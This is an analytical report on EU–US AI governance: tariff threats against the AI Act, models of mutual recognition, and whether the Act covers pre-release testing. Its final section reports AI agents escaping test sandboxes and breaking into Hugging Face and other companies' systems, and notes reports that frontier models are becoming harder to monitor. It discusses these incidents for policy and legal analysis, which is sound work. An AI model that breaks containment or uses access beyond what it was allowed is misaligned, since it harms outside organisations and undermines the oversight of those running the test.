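### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

On the same day, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. The recipients included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop AI models. Ferguson warned them that obeying foreign governments could violate American law.

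The FTC gave the example of a company that promises its customers encrypted messages and then weakens the encryption because a foreign government demands it. Breaking that promise could count as a deceptive practice under the FTC Act. Applying policies written for European law to American users might also violate the Act, according to *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, a note by Skadden lawyers (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025).

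Ferguson named the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, on online safety and on surveillance, but the argument could also apply to AI. Suppose the Californian company advertises a model that never refuses a political question, then makes it more cautious everywhere to meet the EU's rules on manipulation. An American customer could say that the advertisement had become false. The company could avoid the problem by correcting its advertising or limiting the change to Europe. The letters therefore create a legal risk for companies that apply European rules worldwide without telling their customers, but they don't forbid companies to obey the AI Act in Europe.

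### Visa bans, trade investigations and tariff threats

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is the main American legal tool against foreign regulation. It lets the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade official, investigate a foreign government's policy and impose tariffs if the policy is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. The policy doesn't have to break any trade agreement. Trump threatened to use Section 301 in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business under ordinary competition law.

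More pressure followed:

- In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to EU digital rules and fines in general. Its examples of companies that it could target included Mistral.
- On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of promoting censorship. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Breton had also overseen the proposal for the AI Act, but the complaint was about online speech and the Digital Services Act.
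- In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Those are national taxes, not EU rules on AI.
- On 24 July 2026 Trump threatened tariffs and a trade investigation over another penalty against Google, as Digital Journal's *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026) describes. The fine, of $1 billion, was for breaches of the Digital Markets Act, The Next Web reports.
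- On 14 August 2026, twelve days after AI Act enforcement began, Washington threatened action over the EU's environmental and human-rights rules. It argued that Brussels had not kept its promises from the 2025 framework, writes Wälde (2026), in *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*.

The AI Act may have drawn no such threat because no American company had yet been fined under it. Both threats over Google followed a penalty, and the June threat followed plans for a tax. If this pattern holds, the first large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be more likely to trigger a threat than the Commission's requests for documents.

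Tariff threats are also weak evidence about whether the American view is right, since a government can threaten a tariff over a sensible law as easily as over a bad one. The cost falls on people with no part in the dispute, such as Italian winemakers and the Americans who buy their wine. Repeated threats may also be losing their effect. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) relays Politico reporting that EU leaders were open in late November 2026 to a confrontation with Trump over a digital tax.

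### American statements since enforcement began

Since August 2026, American officials have mostly criticised AI regulation in general, or warned about access to the European market, without singling out the AI Office's work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made the fullest statement at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September. He argued that governments need not approach each new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", as quoted in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026).

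The meeting produced a text that G20 leaders are due to consider in Florida in December. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes it as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. The published version, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), is milder. Ministers agreed to use existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to aim new rules at gaps in existing law. They did not rule out new regulators or mention the AI Act.

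They also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". An American official could cite that line against European supervision of a laboratory in California, and the Commission could cite it to defend the EU's right to set conditions for its own market. The line does not settle whose sovereignty should prevail when a model is built in one place and sold in the other.

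In October Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, warned more bluntly that European companies could face "devastating" retaliation if the EU restricted access for American ones, according to Nieuws.nl's *FT* (2026), a Dutch wire story on a Financial Times interview. The Commission's strongest power under the AI Act is therefore also the most likely to bring retaliation, because an order to withdraw a model from the European market would restrict access, whereas a request for information would not.

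### No binding federal law to defer to

The EU could defer to the United States only if US rules protected people at least roughly as well as European ones. As of late 2026, the United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced models. On 29 September, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI under control. The pledge has no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). A developer that broke it might face embarrassment but not a fine, and nobody in Europe could enforce it.

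Supporters of the home-country view can reply that the executive order on AI that Trump signed in June 2026 is a first step in regulation. Europe's own rules for models carried no penalties in their first year. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic also shows that the federal government can already control a powerful model when it thinks security requires it.

The reply is a reasonable prediction, but it doesn't answer the objection today. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot create new duties for private companies unless Congress has already given the president that power. The next president can also revoke it. A security order deals with one emergency and does not require developers to test every powerful model or report every serious incident.

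American critics can also defend their own system with a point Virkkunen made. She told the news site Axios that Europe regulates in advance while American rules often come through court cases, and that the practical differences "are not so big", Stan reports. She also counted hundreds of AI rules in the American states. Courts can impose large costs on a careless company, but usually only after someone has been harmed, and a European victim might have to sue in California.

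The argument that developers should answer first to authorities at home would be stronger if the administration accepted the state laws. They are the closest thing to binding American rules on frontier models, and they come from governments that Americans elected. But the administration has tried to limit them too. An attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a 2025 spending bill failed, according to TechTarget.

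### What the midterm elections may change

In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters worried about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in the Financial Times and summarised by Uuk. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global AI rules with it but expects this to take time.

A US federal law has become more likely. On 24 September the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A violation that lasted a year could cost a developer about $91 million. If such a law passed, the EU would for the first time have a US federal regulator to defer to.

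However, Trump can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He has softened his tone but has not accepted strict rules. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

The election changes even less about trade, because the president still appoints the Trade Representative and can still order a Section 301 investigation. Democrats also won't necessarily take Europe's side. In 2021 Joe Biden's Trade Representative approved tariffs on six countries over their digital taxes, then suspended them to allow for negotiations. A Democratic Congress might welcome European safety rules but still object to a multibillion-dollar fine on an American company.

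## The view that governments should accept each other's rules and reports

If Congress creates a federal AI regulator, the Californian company will have to describe the same model, tests and incidents to officials in Washington and Brussels, on different forms and by different dates. Some researchers, governments and companies want to reduce this duplication without exempting anyone. Each government would keep its own law but accept, for at least some duties, work the company had already done for another.

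Mutual recognition could satisfy American companies that object to paying for compliance twice. It need not open the gap in protection that Europeans fear, because a government would accept only the foreign rules and reports that it considered good enough. Deciding what is good enough is the hard part, and governments have done so with very uneven results for radios, medicines, personal data and derivatives.

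### One form for several governments

Under the most modest proposal, governments would agree only on the questions that reports must answer. If thieves stole the company's model weights, the company would send the same incident report to the AI Office, California and any federal regulator. Each would judge the report under its own law and could still investigate or impose a fine. The company would save some staff time, and officials could compare incidents across countries more easily.

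A common reporting form already exists for general safety practices. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in talks known as the Hiroshima process, and published it in October 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers answer questions about how they identify risks, protect their models and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round that April.

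These answers could not replace a file for the AI Office. They describe a company's general practices, while the AI Act requires information about particular models, and a company writing for the public will leave out anything that a thief or a competitor could use. No official verifies that the answers are true.

A shared form for reporting incidents would be more useful, and it has political support. Finland and Norway led a joint statement in September 2026, which the Finnish president's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories, who included Ursula von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked governments for common standards and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". That could mean a common form, or that governments pass reports on to each other. Passing them on would help the EU more, because its officials would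 hear of an American incident even if the developer did not tell them. It would require confidentiality agreements, which Article 78 of the AI Act allows.

A common form would not change what a company has to report. If one law covers any death and another covers only disasters with many victims, the company must still work out which governments to send its report to, and it must write the report in time to meet the shortest deadline.

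### Accepting another country's testers

The EU could also keep its own rules but let someone abroad check whether a model meets them. Suppose it approved a laboratory in Boston to carry out the evaluations that Article 55 requires. The laboratory would test the Californian company's model against European criteria, and the company would file the results with the AI Office. The Office would still decide whether the company had dealt with the risks, but it would not ask for a second round of tests. Fewer people would have access to a dangerous model, which should appeal to American security agencies.

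Governments have done some of the work that mutual recognition would require. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission, launched a network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. In an early exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. The American and British institutes also jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release. However, no member has to accept another's findings.

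American testing has since grown. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that CAISI, the American testing body, has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are voluntary, as is the testing scheme in Trump's executive order of June 2026. CAISI also concentrates on national security, so its results might help satisfy the Commission about biological weapons but would provide little evidence about threats to fundamental rights.

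Private laboratories could cover more subjects, but lawmakers disagree about whether to require outside evaluation. CSIS found that Illinois had made it compulsory, while California asks developers only to disclose whether they used it. The AI Act doesn't require it either, so the EU has no official list of approved model testers to which it could add an American laboratory.

Electrical goods have a more developed system. The International Electrotechnical Commission sets standards for electrical products. Testing bodies in its schemes review each other's work, and countries are not allowed to repeat a test that another member has done. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) explains that this ban stops governments from making the process more onerous or political. Without it, the Californian company could pay for an approved test in Boston and then face the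 same test in Brussels.

### Equivalence decided by one side

In an equivalence decision, the Commission would examine American law and find that it achieves the same result as some or all of the AI Act. The Californian company would then send its reports to its American regulator and give the AI Office only proof that the American rules covered it. The US government would not have to offer anything in return. California's SB 53 already has a clause that lets the state accept federal rules in a similar way.

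The EU can make an equivalence decision without a treaty, limit it to one duty and withdraw it later. The possibility of withdrawal is a drawback for companies. In June 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty with Switzerland, although nobody had shown that the exchanges had become less safe. A developer that had closed its European compliance team because of an equivalence decision could lose the benefit of that decision in a similar dispute.

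Current American law could not support a decision covering the whole Act. CSIS found broad agreement on how developers should manage risk, but the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state does. The Commission could more easily start with a narrower decision on protecting model weights from theft, since nearly all the frameworks CSIS compared require developers to secure their models.

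The Commission would also have to decide whose law to recognise. European data-protection law lets it approve a single territory within a country, so recognising California's law alone would be a familiar idea to EU officials. But the Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, and if Congress did, the law that the Commission had recognised might no longer apply.

### Full recognition and a plan to certify countries

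With full mutual recognition, the Californian company would file everything with its own regulator, and the EU would treat compliance at home as compliance with the AI Act. The French developer Mistral could sell in the United States on the same terms. The AI Office would know only what American officials chose to share or had to share under the agreement. This is close to the view that developers should answer first to their own government, except that each government must first convince the other that its rules are adequate.

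Trager and colleagues have the most detailed plan of this kind for frontier AI. The group, which included academics and two Microsoft employees, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for advanced civilian AI.
2. Each country writes those standards into its own law. In the version that the plan sketches, this means licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres.
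3. A developer sends details of a planned model, including its data and hardware, to its national regulator before training it.
4. The international organisation checks whether the country has the right laws and can enforce them.
5. Certified countries refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

The plan's example threshold for a model licence is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The plan would therefore regulate more models than the EU does. It would also require a licence, which the EU does not.

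Home regulators deal with the companies mainly for security reasons, because governments with leading AI companies don't want foreign inspectors to learn how those companies build their models. Some countries have tried to learn nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the same could happen with AI. A small country that couldn't afford its own experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies instead.

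Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It cannot ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences if the issuing country's requirements meet the same standards. Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. It checks whether laws work in practice as well as whether they exist, and it publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

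The threat of exclusion works best when many countries can supply the same thing. Europe could ban a small state's airlines with little harm to itself, but it depends far more on American AI. If the United States failed certification because it had no binding federal law, an import ban would cut Europeans off from almost every chatbot they use. The plan lets a small group of countries begin and others join later, but a group without the United States would have little to certify.

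It also presumes that countries with advanced AI have started to regulate it. But three years later, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

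### The international bodies proposed in 2026

Bailey's organisation is the model for Canada's proposal. Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested in September 2026 that the world could use a similar body for "technology stability". According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts and said the body would evaluate models before release. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Solomon called on 3 December for the body to be created "very quickly".

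Solomon's version would test models before release. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, coordinates national regulators and recommends rules that its members then adopt at home, but it doesn't examine a bank's new product before customers can buy it. A board that tested models would need laboratories, secure access and permission from the developers' governments. A developer might give the board access once and send the board's report to every member government, but the report would replace national tests only where each member's law allowed it.

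The Finnish and Norwegian statement goes further in asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The first signatories were von der Leyen and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, which did not include the United States, China, France or Britain. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to the Slovak news report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

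Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes it as a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. It would resemble FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a body. That would give the EU an American body whose tests it could recognise, but Europeans might hesitate to rely on one that American companies helped to run.

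American politics remains the main obstacle. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the US government rejected any push to regulate AI at the UN General Assembly in September, while 20 countries called for stronger oversight. Uuk notes that the EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that the nonprofits that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support Canada's board. Their letter also demanded full enforcement of the AI Act, so they evidently see an international body as an addition to European supervision. A developer could end up answering to both.

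### What the AI Act and trade law already allow

The AI Act has one article on accepting foreign checks, and it does not help the Californian company with its model. It concerns high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, which can need approval from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Under *Article 39*, an organisation from a non-EU country may do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the organisation meets the same requirements as a European body or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Under *Recital 127* in the preamble, the European Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

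Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems. The chapter on general-purpose models has no similar provision, partly because it doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release, so a foreign body would have no certificate to issue. That chapter also doesn't let the Commission declare another country's model rules equivalent, a power the Commission has under EU data-protection and financial law.

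The Commission can still take some steps under the current Act. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice, so a revised Code could adopt a common incident form or name foreign testers whose work signatories may use. A company that doesn't sign the Code may offer the tests and safety plan it prepared for California as its own way of complying. If the Commission accepted them, the company would have something close to recognition, but only while the Commission remained satisfied. Equivalence or full mutual recognition would require either an amendment to the Act or a treaty, which would take priority over the Act.

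World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage recognition without requiring it. Article 2.7 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade asks members to give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's technical rules as equivalent, even where they differ, if the foreign rules fulfil the same objectives. Article 6 asks them to accept foreign test results whenever possible, once they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give the same assurance. The importing country decides in both cases. The preamble to the agreement, which is part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, also protects each country's right to take measures necessary for its essential security.

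The agreement probably does not cover the Californian company's model, because it deals with goods and access through an API looks more like a service. A separate WTO agreement on services allows a government to recognise another country's licences and certificates, but the government must give other members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. If the EU accepted American certificates under those rules, China could ask it to consider Chinese ones.

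Some countries, such as Canada, start from a better position than the United States. The EU's trade agreement with Canada incorporates the TBT Agreement's articles on equivalence and test results and refers to a separate protocol on accepting each other's assessments, according to Lewik's *Article 42 Incorporation of the TBT Agreement CETA*. The protocol covers goods such as toys and machinery. Negotiators could use it as a template for AI, but it doesn't apply to frontier models today.

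### Radios, medicines and ships

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement on 18 May 1998, and it took effect that December. It covered telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device disturbs other devices), electrical safety, pleasure boats, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines. For most of these goods, each side kept its own rules but accepted testing by the other side's laboratories. A laboratory in Munich could certify a radio against American requirements, and the manufacturer could ship it to Boston without a second test.

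The parts on telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility worked. Their requirements were technical and easy to measure, and the American telecoms regulator was already handing much of its certification work to private bodies. The part on electrical safety failed because the American workplace-safety agency wanted to approve each European laboratory through its own procedure, which the EU thought the agreement had made unnecessary. The part on medical devices never became fully operational.

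Mutual recognition of medicine factory inspections took 21 years. The agreement gave each side three years to decide whether the other's inspectors were as good as its own, but that period ended in 2001 without a working arrangement. The US and the EU tried again in 2014, and this time officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) watched Europeans audit each other's inspectorates. Both sides signed a new text in March 2017. The FDA accepted the inspectors of eight EU countries that November and those of all 28 by July 2019. A European factory now normally has one routine inspection instead of two, although the FDA can still send its own staff.

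Congress had also given the FDA clear authority in 2012 to rely on foreign inspectors. Many more factories had opened in China and India since 2001, and each side wanted to send its inspectors there instead of repeating the other's inspections in Europe or the United States.

Mutual recognition went faster for ship equipment. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's approvals for items such as certain life-saving and navigation equipment. Here they could recognise each other's rules as well as each other's tests, because both sets of rules implemented the same international shipping treaties.

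Recognition can also weaken after it has begun. Under an aviation agreement in force since 2011, European officials relied heavily on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. The European regulator grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did and carried out its own review before letting it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. A European AI regulator that relied on American tests would also want to be free to restrict a model and review it independently, especially if the American tester relied on what the developer told it.

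### Three decisions on American data protection

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it less well. The Commission can lift the restriction by deciding that another country's protection is adequate, and it has done this three times for American companies that promise to follow a set of privacy principles.

The European Commission adopted the first decision, Safe Harbour, in 2000. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck the decision down in October 2015. It held that American protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, and that Europeans had no way to challenge surveillance of their data. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July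 2016, with an American ombudsperson to hear complaints. The Court struck that down in July 2020 because surveillance still went further than necessary and the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. More than 5,000 companies had been using Privacy Shield, and the Court gave them no grace period.

The third decision, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on an executive order by President Biden that limited surveillance and created a review court for complaints. The French legislator Philippe Latombe challenged the decision, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed to the Court of Justice. In January 2025 the Trump administration had removed the Democratic members of a privacy oversight board that the Commission had cited in its decision.

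In both defeats, the companies' own promises mattered less than what the American government could do with the data, which no company could change. The United States made its concessions largely through executive orders and letters, which a later president can withdraw. An equivalence decision on AI that relied on an executive order or on the White House pledge of September 2026 would have the same weakness. It could also be challenged in court, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights and someone harmed by an American model could argue that the Commission had accepted too little protection.

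### Clearing houses

Financial regulators had more success. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative, so that if one goes bankrupt the other still receives its money. It protects itself by collecting collateral from both. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU and the United States both required many trades to go through clearing houses. A 2012 EU law also required foreign clearing houses to obtain recognition before they could serve European banks directly.

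The two sides argued for about three years, mainly over collateral. European rules required enough to cover two days of price movements for certain trades. American rules required enough for one day, but their method of calculation often produced a larger total. On 10 February 2016 the two sides announced a compromise. The European Commission declared the American rules equivalent in March, on condition that American clearing houses met some European requirements, including two days of cover for certain trades. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission let European clearing houses satisfy many of its rules by following EU law.

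Both sides had a lot to lose without recognition. European banks would have had to hold much more capital against their trades in Chicago, and American clearing houses could have lost European customers. The regulators were also comparing numbers, so they could see how far apart they were and compromise.

The arrangement has lasted, but the EU later took back some control. A 2019 law lets the EU's markets authority directly supervise the foreign clearing houses that matter most to European financial stability. The main reason for the law was that Britain's departure would leave Europe's largest clearing houses outside the EU. A government can therefore recognise a foreign regulator and still keep some power over the companies that regulator supervises.

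### Which duties could governments recognise first?

The successful agreements covered narrow technical questions that both sides already regulated. Experts in different countries can compare measures of radio interference, factory hygiene and collateral. Frontier AI has fewer such measures, and the institutes' trouble with differing methods suggests that even two competent testers may disagree about the same model. Protecting model weights from theft is probably the best candidate for mutual recognition, since both sides want it and auditors already know how to examine computer security. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons could follow if American agencies agreed to show European officials how they run them. Copyright and fundamental rights are poor candidates because the two legal systems differ on what the law should protect.

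The medicines agreement also suggests that officials have to watch each other work. Comparing the two laws on paper achieved little between 1998 and 2001, while joint visits led to recognition within five years. The AI Office could send staff to observe an American evaluation, and CAISI could send staff to observe one in Brussels, without either government changing its law. This would add to the workload of the AI Office, which is already short of technical staff, but it might save work later.

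It is harder to give both governments a reason to agree. The US government has little reason to negotiate while it regards European rules as a trade barrier that it might remove with tariffs, and the EU has little reason to give up its powers while American developers face no general federal safety law. A law like the one Senators Schatz and Warner proposed would give both a reason. American companies would face two full sets of duties and would want relief, and the EU would have an American regulator whose work it could inspect.

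The older agreements hardly had to deal with rapid change. A factory inspection in 2019 resembled one in 2014, but AI developers release new models every few months, and tests that were demanding last year may be too easy now. If the EU and the United States spent five years agreeing on a particular test, it would be obsolete before they finished. They would do better to recognise competent testers, who can change their methods as models improve, and to check regularly that those testers remain competent.

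## Does the AI Act reach testing and incidents outside Europe?

If the EU accepted American test results, this would help developers only with tests that European law covers, and lawyers disagree about which tests those are. The AI Act exempts much of the work developers do before releasing a model. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and the European Commission must now decide whether it can hold the companies responsible under the Act.

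### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face and compromised part of its infrastructure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

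Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's Reuters story *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic explained in a September assessment that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. By then, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in. Soares writes that Google reported a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems.

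### How the Commission has responded

According to Foo, officials told reporters on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that both companies had privately informed the Commission of the first incidents before publishing anything. Benifei's complaint about learning of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog therefore seems to describe the Parliament's experience, not the Commission's.

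The Commission's later steps were more formal:

- On 9 October Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel that the first requests for information covered three topics. One was security, including whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, Constantin reports.
- On 14 October she spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin without naming the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.
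- In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.
- On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal cases could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information, Stanciuc writes.

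Opening a case would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. The Commission would have to choose carefully which breach to allege, because the attack on Hugging Face and the first three break-ins by Claude came before 2 August, when it gained the power to fine. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so the companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened in July. A case about failures that continued after 2 August, such as a poor risk assessment that nobody corrected, would avoid that objection. Bloomberg's sources described the possible breach as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

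### What Article 2(8) exempts

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a developer places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell added that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

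Other parts of the Act support this reading. According to Recital 97, in the preamble, the duties for model providers should apply once a model is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out research models and prototypes. A company puts an AI system into service only by supplying it for first use, or by itself using it in the EU, for its intended purpose. A company whose agent breaks out of a test in California has therefore not put it into service.

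The exception for real-world testing does not answer Scannell, even though Hugging Face is part of the real world. The Act defines such testing narrowly, as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A company trying out a diagnostic program in a working hospital would fit the definition. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their models isolated, so neither was running such a trial.

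The Commission could reply that lawmakers wanted to protect outsiders from experiments, and that a test that touches live systems endangers them even if the developer didn't plan for it to. This argument fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, because a misconfiguration had already connected Anthropic's tests to the internet.

Even if the Act were read narrowly, victims would still have other laws to use. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, Bot Mutiny reports.

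### Duties that begin before release

The Commission's 2025 guidelines also rest on its view that duties run from pre-training to retirement. They treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, before or after release, as a single model. The security and incident-reporting commitments in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, also cover a model's whole life.

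Article 55 gives this view some support because the risks it covers include those from a model's development. Under the preamble, providers should also carry out adversarial testing, particularly before they first release a model. It would be odd for the Act to require a company to test whether its model can hack but not to run that test safely.

The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can also arise before training starts. At least one duty therefore applies to a model that nobody can buy yet, so the Act's boundary is less clear than Scannell suggests. But sending a notice is a much smaller burden than having the Commission supervise experiments. The preamble presents early notice as a way for the AI Office to prepare for models coming to market. Someone could accept the duty to notify and still think the tests are exempt.

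These provisions fit together best if most of the duties become binding when the developer releases the model but also cover what it did beforehand. On this reading, a developer that sold a model in Europe would have to show that it had managed the risks since the start of training. The Commission could not intervene while the developer was testing the model. Once the model was on sale, the Commission could ask how the developer had run those tests and fine it for carelessness. A developer that never sold the model would not have to explain any of this to the Commission.

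No court has ruled on this reading, and experts have not agreed on an interpretation. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

### When a model escapes from a test

A Commission official gave Euronews a different account of when the Act applies, speaking anonymously. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny writes that, according to Euronews, the Commission likens such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

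The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, since a European company suffers the same damage whether or not the model that attacked it was on sale. The Scientific Panel's experts also warned Virkkunen in October that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. These are good reasons to have a law on escaped models, but they don't show that the AI Act is one. No article of the Act treats an escape as a release, and Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped.

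Gori pointed to the same gap. The AI Act is product legislation, and its duties depend on someone placing a product on the market or putting it into service. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that a product left their control against their will. Gori asked whether that defence should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

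The Commission may have a better argument under its guideline that the Act covers internal uses affecting the rights of people in the EU. If an escaped agent copied European customers' personal data, the Commission could say the test had affected their rights. The developer would answer that the guideline is about deliberate uses, such as screening job applicants in Paris, and cannot override Article 2(8).

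Even if the Act applies, some of the Commission's strongest powers are of little use against an unreleased model, because there is nothing on the market to withdraw or recall. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify which precautions they could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem.

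### Three test cases

The choice of reading matters more for some incidents than for others. The table applies each one to three invented cases.

| Case | Scannell: development and testing are exempt | Commission official: an escape that affects the EU market triggers the Act | Commission's lifecycle view: duties run from pre-training to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model escapes and damages a European hospital | Exempt | Covered | Covered if the developer later releases the model, doubtful otherwise |
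| A model already on sale in the EU does the same during a test | Probably covered, because Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release | Covered | Covered |
| An internal model that the developer never sells harms only people outside Europe | Exempt | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Suppose an unreleased model escapes while the Californian company is testing it, and deletes records at a hospital in Lyon. Whether the Act applies may depend on what counts as the same model. Developers often make several versions from one pre-training run, and under the Commission's guidelines these are all one model. If the company already sold an older version from the same run in France, the Commission could argue that the escaped version was on the market too. If that is right, Article 2(8) would exempt only models from a new pre-training run, and the Act would cover many more laboratory tests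 than Scannell's reading suggests.

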